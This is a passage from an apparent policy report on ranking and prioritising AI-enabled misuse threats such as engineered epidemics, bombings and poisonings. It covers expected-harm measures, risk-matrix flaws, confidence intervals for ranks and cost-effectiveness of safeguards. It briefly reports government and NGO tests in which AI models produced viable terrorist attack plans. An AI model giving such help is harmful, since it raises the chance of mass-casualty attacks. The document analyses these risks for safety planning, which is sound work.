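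Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing may come to think it likely. Underwriters who did not write the story can judge it more sceptically and give it a very low probability. This separation is especially important when stories are detailed, because each added detail can make a story more believable but makes that exact story less likely.

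The separation helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers. In their model, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as a scenario becomes more exaggerated. They acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who ignores the exercise may be less likely to raise a false alarm than one who uses it.

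Nobody has yet tested the full procedure on AI risks. The mathematical argument for it is also weaker than it looks, because it treats the procedure's own estimate as the truth when measuring the error of analysts who don't speculate. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios, but the example above shows how it can be worse. If the true chance of scenario C is 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the correct total is 32 deaths a year. The speculative estimate of 131 is then 99 too high, while the estimate from the record alone is 12 too low.

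The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average zero. If all the underwriters make the same mistake, more rounds won't remove it. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out the heaviest tails from section three. Finally, it assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to come in clusters.

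Underwriters may not be the best people to supply the probabilities either. Insurers' models are much better at estimating the damage from a given attack than how often it will happen (see section six), and few insurers have experience of engineered pathogens. Someone also has to decide how broad each scenario is. The chance of an attack on that exact corner in Atlanta is practically zero, so the underwriters need to price the whole family of similar attacks. If three scenarios belong to the same family, adding up their prices counts the same risk three times.

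Publishing the scenarios could also give attackers ideas, and writers may keep returning to dramatic or familiar disasters. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private and using varied teams of writers.

A small trial could test part of the procedure. The organisers would give several teams of underwriters, working separately, the same ten scenarios, including a few little-known real attacks with the names and places changed. The real cases would show how well the teams estimate losses. If the teams' probabilities for the invented cases differed a hundredfold, as they easily might, the evaluator would know not to base a ranking on any one team's figures.

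## Turning uncertain estimates into an order of priority

Once an evaluator has estimated the yearly probability and death toll for every category, however roughly, the ranking still depends on how they combine the two. This choice matters most for heavy-tailed threats, because the usual measures differ mainly in how they treat rare, very large events.

### Four measures, four orders

The next table compares two invented categories with Righetti's lone-attacker epidemic at its baseline chance of 0.15% a year. For simplicity, every epidemic in the table kills 2.5 million people, the average.

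| | Many small attacks | One large attack | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 300 deaths every year | 2% chance a year of 2,000 deaths | 0.15% chance a year of 2.5 million deaths |
| Yearly chance of any deaths | 100% | 2% | 0.15% |
| Expected annual harm | 300 | 40 | 3,750 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | 300 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Tail value at risk, worst 1% of years | 300 | 2,000 | 375,000 |

Each of the four measures gives a different order. The small attacks rank first by yearly chance, the large attack by 1-in-200-year loss, and the epidemic by the other two measures, which rank different threats second.

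The 1-in-200-year loss is a common standard, and European insurers must hold enough capital to survive one. At 0.15% a year, the epidemic is less likely than 1 in 200 (0.5%), so it adds nothing to that loss, however many people it would kill. If AI passes both of Righetti's thresholds, the chance rises to 1.05% and the 1-in-200-year loss rises from zero to 2.5 million deaths (about 1.1 million on Righetti's full severity curve), far above the loss for either of the other two categories.

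The chance rose only sevenfold, and the whole jump happens when it passes 0.5%. Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so an evaluator who used this standard could put the epidemic first or last without contradicting the evidence.

Tail value at risk does not change abruptly in this way. When all of a category's deaths fall in fewer than 1% of years, its tail value at risk, the average over the worst 1% of years, is exactly 100 times its expected annual harm. The two measures therefore rank such rare catastrophes in the same order. They can rank threats differently when at least one causes deaths more often, as with the small attacks and the large attack in the table.

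Expected annual harm is the better default for ranking, because it counts every death equally and evaluators can add it up across categories. An evaluator might reasonably think a million deaths in one year are worse than a million spread over a century, since hospitals and governments might fail. In that case, the evaluator should state the extra weight, for example by counting each death beyond the first 100,000 in an event as two. Switching to a tail measure adds a similar weight, but readers can't see how large it is.

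### Why risk matrices misorder heavy-tailed threats

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as "medium" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Such a matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher priority.

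*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce spill is rated negligible and gets medium priority, while the 10-pound spill is rated marginal or critical and gets high priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

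Cox also warns that matrices can be "worse than useless", producing worse decisions than chance, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose an evaluator rates likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A threat in the lower half of both scales is "low", and a threat in the upper half of only one is "medium". A threat rated 0.4 on both scales is then low, with a product of 0.16, while a threat with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.05 is medium, although its product is only 0.045. AI misuse closely follows the pattern Cox describes, since fraud is common and mostly small, while engineered epidemics would be rare and enormous.

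Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with ranges, simulations and exceedance curves. When no incidents have been recorded, these methods rely on the same poor inputs as a matrix, but readers can at least see the inputs and change them.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government uses a more careful matrix to compare threats as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%) for likelihood.

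The scales are logarithmic. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* says that each likelihood band in the 2023 edition was about five times as high as the one below. Equal steps would put most catastrophic threats in the lowest likelihood band. If the impact bands also rise fivefold, a threat that is one band less likely than another but one band more severe has about the same expected harm, so evaluators can rank threats roughly by adding the two scores.

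Adding the likelihood and impact scores fails in the top impact band, which has no upper limit. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* links that band in an earlier edition to more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage. Suppose one attack has a 4% chance of killing 1,200 people and another has a 0.8% chance of killing 100,000. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 2. The matrix therefore ranks the first attack higher, although its expected toll is 48 deaths and the second's is 800.

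In the 2026 register, a pandemic and the loss of drinking water share the highest position, with catastrophic impact and high likelihood, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. This compression may be right for emergency planners, who have to prepare for both, but it doesn't show which would do more harm.

Each score describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This exclusion suits the register's main purpose, which is to help people plan for consequences that many emergencies share, since a hospital cannot sensibly keep beds for every imaginable disaster. But it is a serious fault when ranking heavy-tailed threats. In section three's category B, a reasonable worst case would probably leave out attacks that kill 10,000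 or more people, which happen about once in 1,000 years but account for half of the expected deaths.

The register also uses a two-year period for malicious risks and a five-year period for other risks, because malicious threats change faster. If an attack and an accident each have a 1.2% yearly chance, the attack has a 2.4% chance over two years and the accident has a 5.9% chance over five, so the accident scores one point higher. An evaluator should convert both figures to yearly chances before comparing them.

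In the register's 2023 edition, officials grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale understates the group's average harm. If each impact step is fivefold, a threat scoring 5 does 625 times as much harm as one scoring 1. Their average score of 3 represents 25 times the smaller harm, but the average of the two harms is 313 times the smaller one. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives an example where the grouping mattered. The register rated cyberattacks on infrastructure "moderate" as a group, but rated a failure of the national electricity system "catastrophic".

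### Confidence intervals for ranks

A ranking from first to last looks equally definite whether the estimates are precise or little more than guesses. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, worked out how to give each rank a confidence interval, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, provide software for it. The basic method has three steps:

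1. Estimate the difference between every pair of categories, with its standard error.
2. Give each difference a confidence interval wide enough that all the intervals are right together 95% of the time.
3. For each category, count how many others are clearly above it and how many are clearly below it.

The possible ranks then run from

1 + (number clearly above) to (number of categories) − (number clearly below)

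A 95% interval for a single comparison extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Five independent estimates give ten pairs to compare, and the intervals have to extend about 2.73 standard errors to each side to keep 95% confidence across all ten comparisons together.

Among the five highest risks in section eight's Delphi study, the largest gap in the chance of catastrophe is 8.7 points, between dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and false information (12.8%). Its standard error is about 3.4 points if the panels are independent. The gap would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested, but when all five risks are compared, it would have to exceed 9.2 points. None of the ten gaps between pairs of risks is large enough, so by this measure each risk could rank anywhere from first to fifth.

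The next example uses invented estimates of how many deaths AI adds each year. Because the uncertainty is multiplicative, the evaluator compares logarithms. A standard error of "× 5" means the estimate could easily be five times too high or too low.

| Category | Estimate | Standard error | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 10,000 | × 5 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
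| Attacks on infrastructure | 1,000 | × 3 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Bombings | 200 | × 2 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| Poisonings | 100 | × 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1–5 |
| Shootings | 10 | × 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

The estimate for epidemics is 100 times the estimate for poisonings, but the ratio would have to exceed about 160 to establish that epidemics rank higher. The evidence supports at most two tiers. Shootings belong in the lower one, and poisonings may too. Chetverikov and colleagues also describe a confidence set for the top few places in a ranking. If the evaluator could fund tests for two of these categories, four would still be candidates.

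Finer categories usually make rankings less certain. Mogstad and colleagues found that social mobility rankings were fairly certain for America's 50 largest local labour markets, but much less informative for all such markets or for smaller neighbourhoods. An evaluator who splits "biological attacks" into ten pathways should likewise expect a less informative ranking.

An exact test can compare counts even when samples are very small. If 9 known plots involved bombs and 4 involved poison, the evaluator calculates how often 13 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 9 heads. The probability is 13%, so the counts are not enough to establish that bomb plots are more common. With 12 and 4, the probability is 3.8%, which would pass the usual 5% test for a single comparison. But five categories allow 20 one-way comparisons, so the smallest of the 20 probabilities would have to be below 0.25%.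 Even a result that passed would rank only known plots, so the detection problems from section four would still apply.

The general method assumes roughly normal errors, which is a poor assumption for average losses when the tail index is below 2. For models like Righetti's, it is easier to draw every uncertain input at random many thousands of times, rank the categories in each draw, and report how often each category comes first. Inputs that several categories share, such as how readily criminals adopt AI, should take the same value for all of them within a draw. Errors in those inputs then partly cancel when the categories are compared, so the order may be more certain than it looks from the separate intervals.

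### When the tail itself is uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about a tail can make the expected loss infinite. Analysts have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for error in that estimate turns even a thin-tailed bell curve into one with a power-law tail. Weitzman combined this with a standard economic assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss was then unbounded, a result he called the dismal theorem.

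Something similar can happen with section three's Pareto tail, even if an evaluator simply counts deaths. Suppose every attack kills at least 10 people and the tail index is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The mean is finite for every index above 1, but the average of those means depends on how close to 1 the evaluator lets the index get.

| Lowest index allowed | Average of the means, in deaths per attack |
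|---|---|
| 1.1 | 36 |
| 1.01 | 57 |
| 1.001 | 79 |
| 1.0001 | 102 |

Each further step towards 1 adds about 23 deaths to the average, so the average grows without limit. The evaluator's overall expectation is therefore infinite, even though almost every candidate curve has a finite mean.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of avoiding a loss rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The second condition implies that society should pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, but people do not behave this way about asteroids, for example. Nordhaus also thought that societies could learn about a developing climate catastrophe and change course. Weitzman accepted that losses must have some limit, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where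 the analyst sets it.

Nordhaus's objection is more useful for ranking. If several categories have infinite expected harm, expected harm cannot rank them, and a very speculative threat would count as much as a well-supported one. Weitzman's argument still gives reason to distrust a finite estimate from a single fitted curve. His point about the limit also applies to misuse, as the table of upper bounds in section three showed. Nordhaus's hope of changing course is less realistic for a fast epidemic or computer worm than for a climate that warms over decades.

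Evaluators can use three rules when expected harm is unbounded or depends mainly on an unknown tail. The simplest is to cap the loss at a level justified by how the harm occurs, then repeat the ranking with a higher and a lower cap. If the order changes, evaluators should put the categories that switch places in the same tier.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. In this invented example, a budget can pay for biological safeguards, explosives safeguards or half of each. The figures are deaths prevented per year, with regret in brackets.

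| Choice | Light tail | Middle tail | Heavy tail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4 (56) | 100 (0) | 2,000 (0) | 56 |
| Explosives | 60 (0) | 60 (40) | 60 (1,940) | 1,940 |
| Half of each | 32 (28) | 80 (20) | 1,030 (970) | 970 |

Minimax regret favours the biological safeguards. Without the heavy-tailed model, however, the largest regrets would be 56, 40 and 28, and the split budget would rank first. The rule does not require an estimate of how likely the heavy tail is, but the ranking can still depend on whether the analyst includes that model.

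A third rule is to rank one category above another only if it ranks higher under every credible model. This often leaves pairs unranked, which fairly reflects the evidence and fits well with tiers. The evaluator still has to defend the list of credible models, so they should publish it along with any models they rejected.

### Ranking safeguards instead of threats

The most harmful threat is not always the best place to spend the next dollar. A ranking of safeguards uses a different measure:

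priority = (expected harm prevented − harm from attackers who switch methods) / cost

In the next example, again with invented figures, biology is by far the largest threat, but the developer already has good biological filters.

| | More biological filtering | New filter for bomb-making help | New filter for poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths AI adds a year | 3,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Share the safeguard would prevent | 1% | 40% | 30% |
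| Deaths prevented before switching | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Deaths from attackers who switch | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Net deaths prevented | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Cost | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Net deaths prevented per $1 million | 3 | 15 | 5 |

Biological misuse causes 15 times as many deaths as bombing, but spending another million dollars on the bombing filter prevents five times as many deaths as spending it on biological filtering. The order would change if the extra biological filtering prevented more than 5% of the 3,000 deaths from biological misuse. This doesn't justify moving money out of the existing biological filters, because removing them could raise deaths far above 3,000. The cost of a filter should include the legitimate requests it blocks, such as a chemistry teacher's, as well as engineering and computing.

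Working down such a list can still waste money. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated, funding them in order of priority conflicts with choosing the best set. Overlapping safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose a filter and an identity check each prevent 50 deaths alone but only 55 together, because they stop mostly the same people, and an unrelated safeguard prevents 30. If all three cost the same and the budget covers two, funding the top two prevents 55 deaths, while funding the filter and the unrelated safeguard prevents 80.

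A study can also be worth funding if its result could change a decision. Suppose an evaluator must choose between two safeguards that cost the same. One is certain to prevent 60 deaths a year. The other has a 30% chance of preventing 150 and a 70% chance of preventing only 10, an average of 52, so the evaluator would choose the first. If a study could show for certain how well the second safeguard works, the evaluator could choose it only when it would prevent 150 deaths. The average would then be 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 87 deaths prevented a year, 27 more than without the study.

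Real studies make mistakes, and the calculation can allow for both false alarms and missed signals, according to a National Academies text. If the study correctly identified a good safeguard 80% of the time and wrongly approved a bad one 10% of the time, its value would fall from 27 deaths a year to about 18. A study that could not change the choice has no value for this purpose. This is probably true of many efforts to refine the number of small attacks, while a better estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack could change a great deal.

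### Should conventional attacks rank alongside CBRN?

Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that conventional threats should be given similar weight to CBRN threats. In his most specific argument, he compares two pairs of attacks. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, while the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

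Strong evidence supports the premise that conventional attacks are far more common. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Good evidence also suggests that safeguards are weak. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) recounts a November 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to stop terrorists using their services.

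Those tests show that models will help, but they don't measure how much deadlier that help makes an attack. CSIS expects lower-level attackers to become only modestly more competent, because stress, inexperience and poor logistics would still defeat many of them. Brobst's paired cases also differ in ways that a chatbot could hardly change. The Oklahoma City bombers had served in the army, and the Paris attackers belonged to an organisation that had trained and financed them. CSIS adds that even small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks.

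If AI turned five attacks a year on the scale of Boston into attacks on the scale of Oklahoma City, it would add 815 deaths a year. An AI past both of Righetti's thresholds, without further safeguards, would add about 22,500 expected deaths a year through lone-attacker epidemics, using the median probabilities and the average death toll. By this rough calculation, Brobst would need to show that the chance of attackers having such an AI is below about 4% for conventional attacks to rank higher. If Righetti's rate of attempts were ten times too high, the chance would need to be below 36%.

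The case for putting biology first therefore depends on severity and on a rate of attempts that nobody has measured. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt that the rate is high: the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. It also asks whether a typical American mass shooter, with no particular expertise, would choose a bioweapon over a gun. But Righetti's baseline already assumes very few attempts. At 8.1 virus attacks per 1,000 years, the chance of none in 25 years is 82%, so the rarity of attacks is consistent with the model. The severity premise is stronger, since natural epidemics have killed millions of people, far more than a shooting could.

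Biological attacks should therefore rank at least as high as conventional ones on expected harm, and probably higher. Brobst's evidence does not show that the two threats deserve equal weight. His recommendations may still deserve early funding, because companies have done much less about conventional attacks and the next safeguard may be inexpensive. He considers better safeguards around conventional weapons the most important step, especially for requests to translate technical manuals or design replacement parts. Engineers and translators make similar requests every day, so whether a filter is worth having could depend on how many legitimate users it would block.

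Heath instead proposes making terrorism its own risk category. He argues that it connects several existing categories, including CBRN, cyberattacks and information manipulation. He recommends regular red-team exercises, a shared channel for intelligence on terrorists' use of AI, and permanent staff and funding at government AI institutes.

Heath is right that the companies' frameworks have a gap, but terrorism would fit poorly as a row in a ranking. It describes a motive, while CBRN and cyber describe means, so a terrorist's biological attack would count in two rows, and a school shooting without a political aim would count in none of these. Heath's proposal works better as a way to organise staff and tests. A terrorism team could supply evidence on attackers' intentions and methods for every row, and the ranking could keep section two's units of actor, target and means.

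Some critics accept the focus on catastrophes but object to the choice of catastrophe. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus. They say this leaves too little scrutiny of states, organised groups, chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but do not detail whether it could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

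The premise that a virus test is a poor proxy for other threats is well supported. Making a nerve agent takes different materials and skills from making a virus, so good results on a test of one are weak evidence about the other. Nobody has published estimates for anthrax or state programmes comparable to Righetti's, so the absence of these threats from the top of current rankings reflects missing research at least as much as low risk.

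Hersman and Nelson also suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. This claim has less support. In the best-known case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological agents before it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is evidence that attackers move between methods, but the cult moved from biological weapons to chemical ones, which were easier.

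### Tiers, reasons and triggers

An evaluator can publish tiers instead of a numbered list. "Possible leader" here means a category that the evaluator cannot exclude from first place.

| Tier | Rule for entry | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A possible leader under every credible model | Tests every major model before release; checks that safeguards work |
| 2 | A possible leader under some credible models | Tests regularly; funds cheap safeguards; studies the assumption that decides the tier |
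| 3 | Not a possible leader under any credible model | Monitors for change; still funds any safeguard with a high return |
| Unranked | Too little evidence for even a rough range | Writes fixed scenarios and sets a date to try again |

The unranked tier keeps little-studied threats from being mistaken for low risks. According to the National Academies text, a US Institute of Medicine committee similarly recommended in 2013 using scenarios for events whose likelihood or impact is almost unknown. State biological programmes might start in the unranked tier.

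Each category's tier needs a written reason that includes the measure, the estimate, the most influential assumption and the value at which the category would change tier. For lone-attacker epidemics, the reason could include the estimate of 22,500 deaths, the rate of attempts behind it and the 4% break-even chance against conventional attacks. Safeguards go on a separate list, ranked by harm prevented per dollar, with overlaps marked.

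The evaluator should also decide in advance which events will trigger a new ranking, so that the timing doesn't depend on frightening headlines or commercial pressure. The next table lists some possible triggers.

| Trigger | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|
| A controlled trial finds that AI raises novices' success by a stated amount | Chance of success |
| A developer releases open weights as capable as a model that had strong safeguards | Access, and the value of every developer's safeguards |
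| Investigators show that AI supplied a step the attacker could not have managed otherwise | Harm that AI adds |
| Tests show that a safeguard fails, or that a new one works | Chance of success; order of safeguards |
| Evidence shows that attackers have changed methods | Attempts in both the old and the new category |
| A year passes | Everything |

Forecasts can supply further triggers if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. Somebody also has to notice when a trigger occurs. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered across intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers, and has proposed a centre to bring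 it together. A bill that Heath describes would require US intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI annually for six years, which would at least set a regular date for review.

The more the estimates differed beforehand, the more a single attack should change their average. If yearly chances of 0.5%, 1% and 2% were equally plausible, their average was 1.17%, and one attack within a year raises it only to 1.5%. If the equally plausible chances were instead section eight's three expert answers of 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, the same attack raises the average from 1.7% to 4.9%, because it almost rules out the two lower answers.
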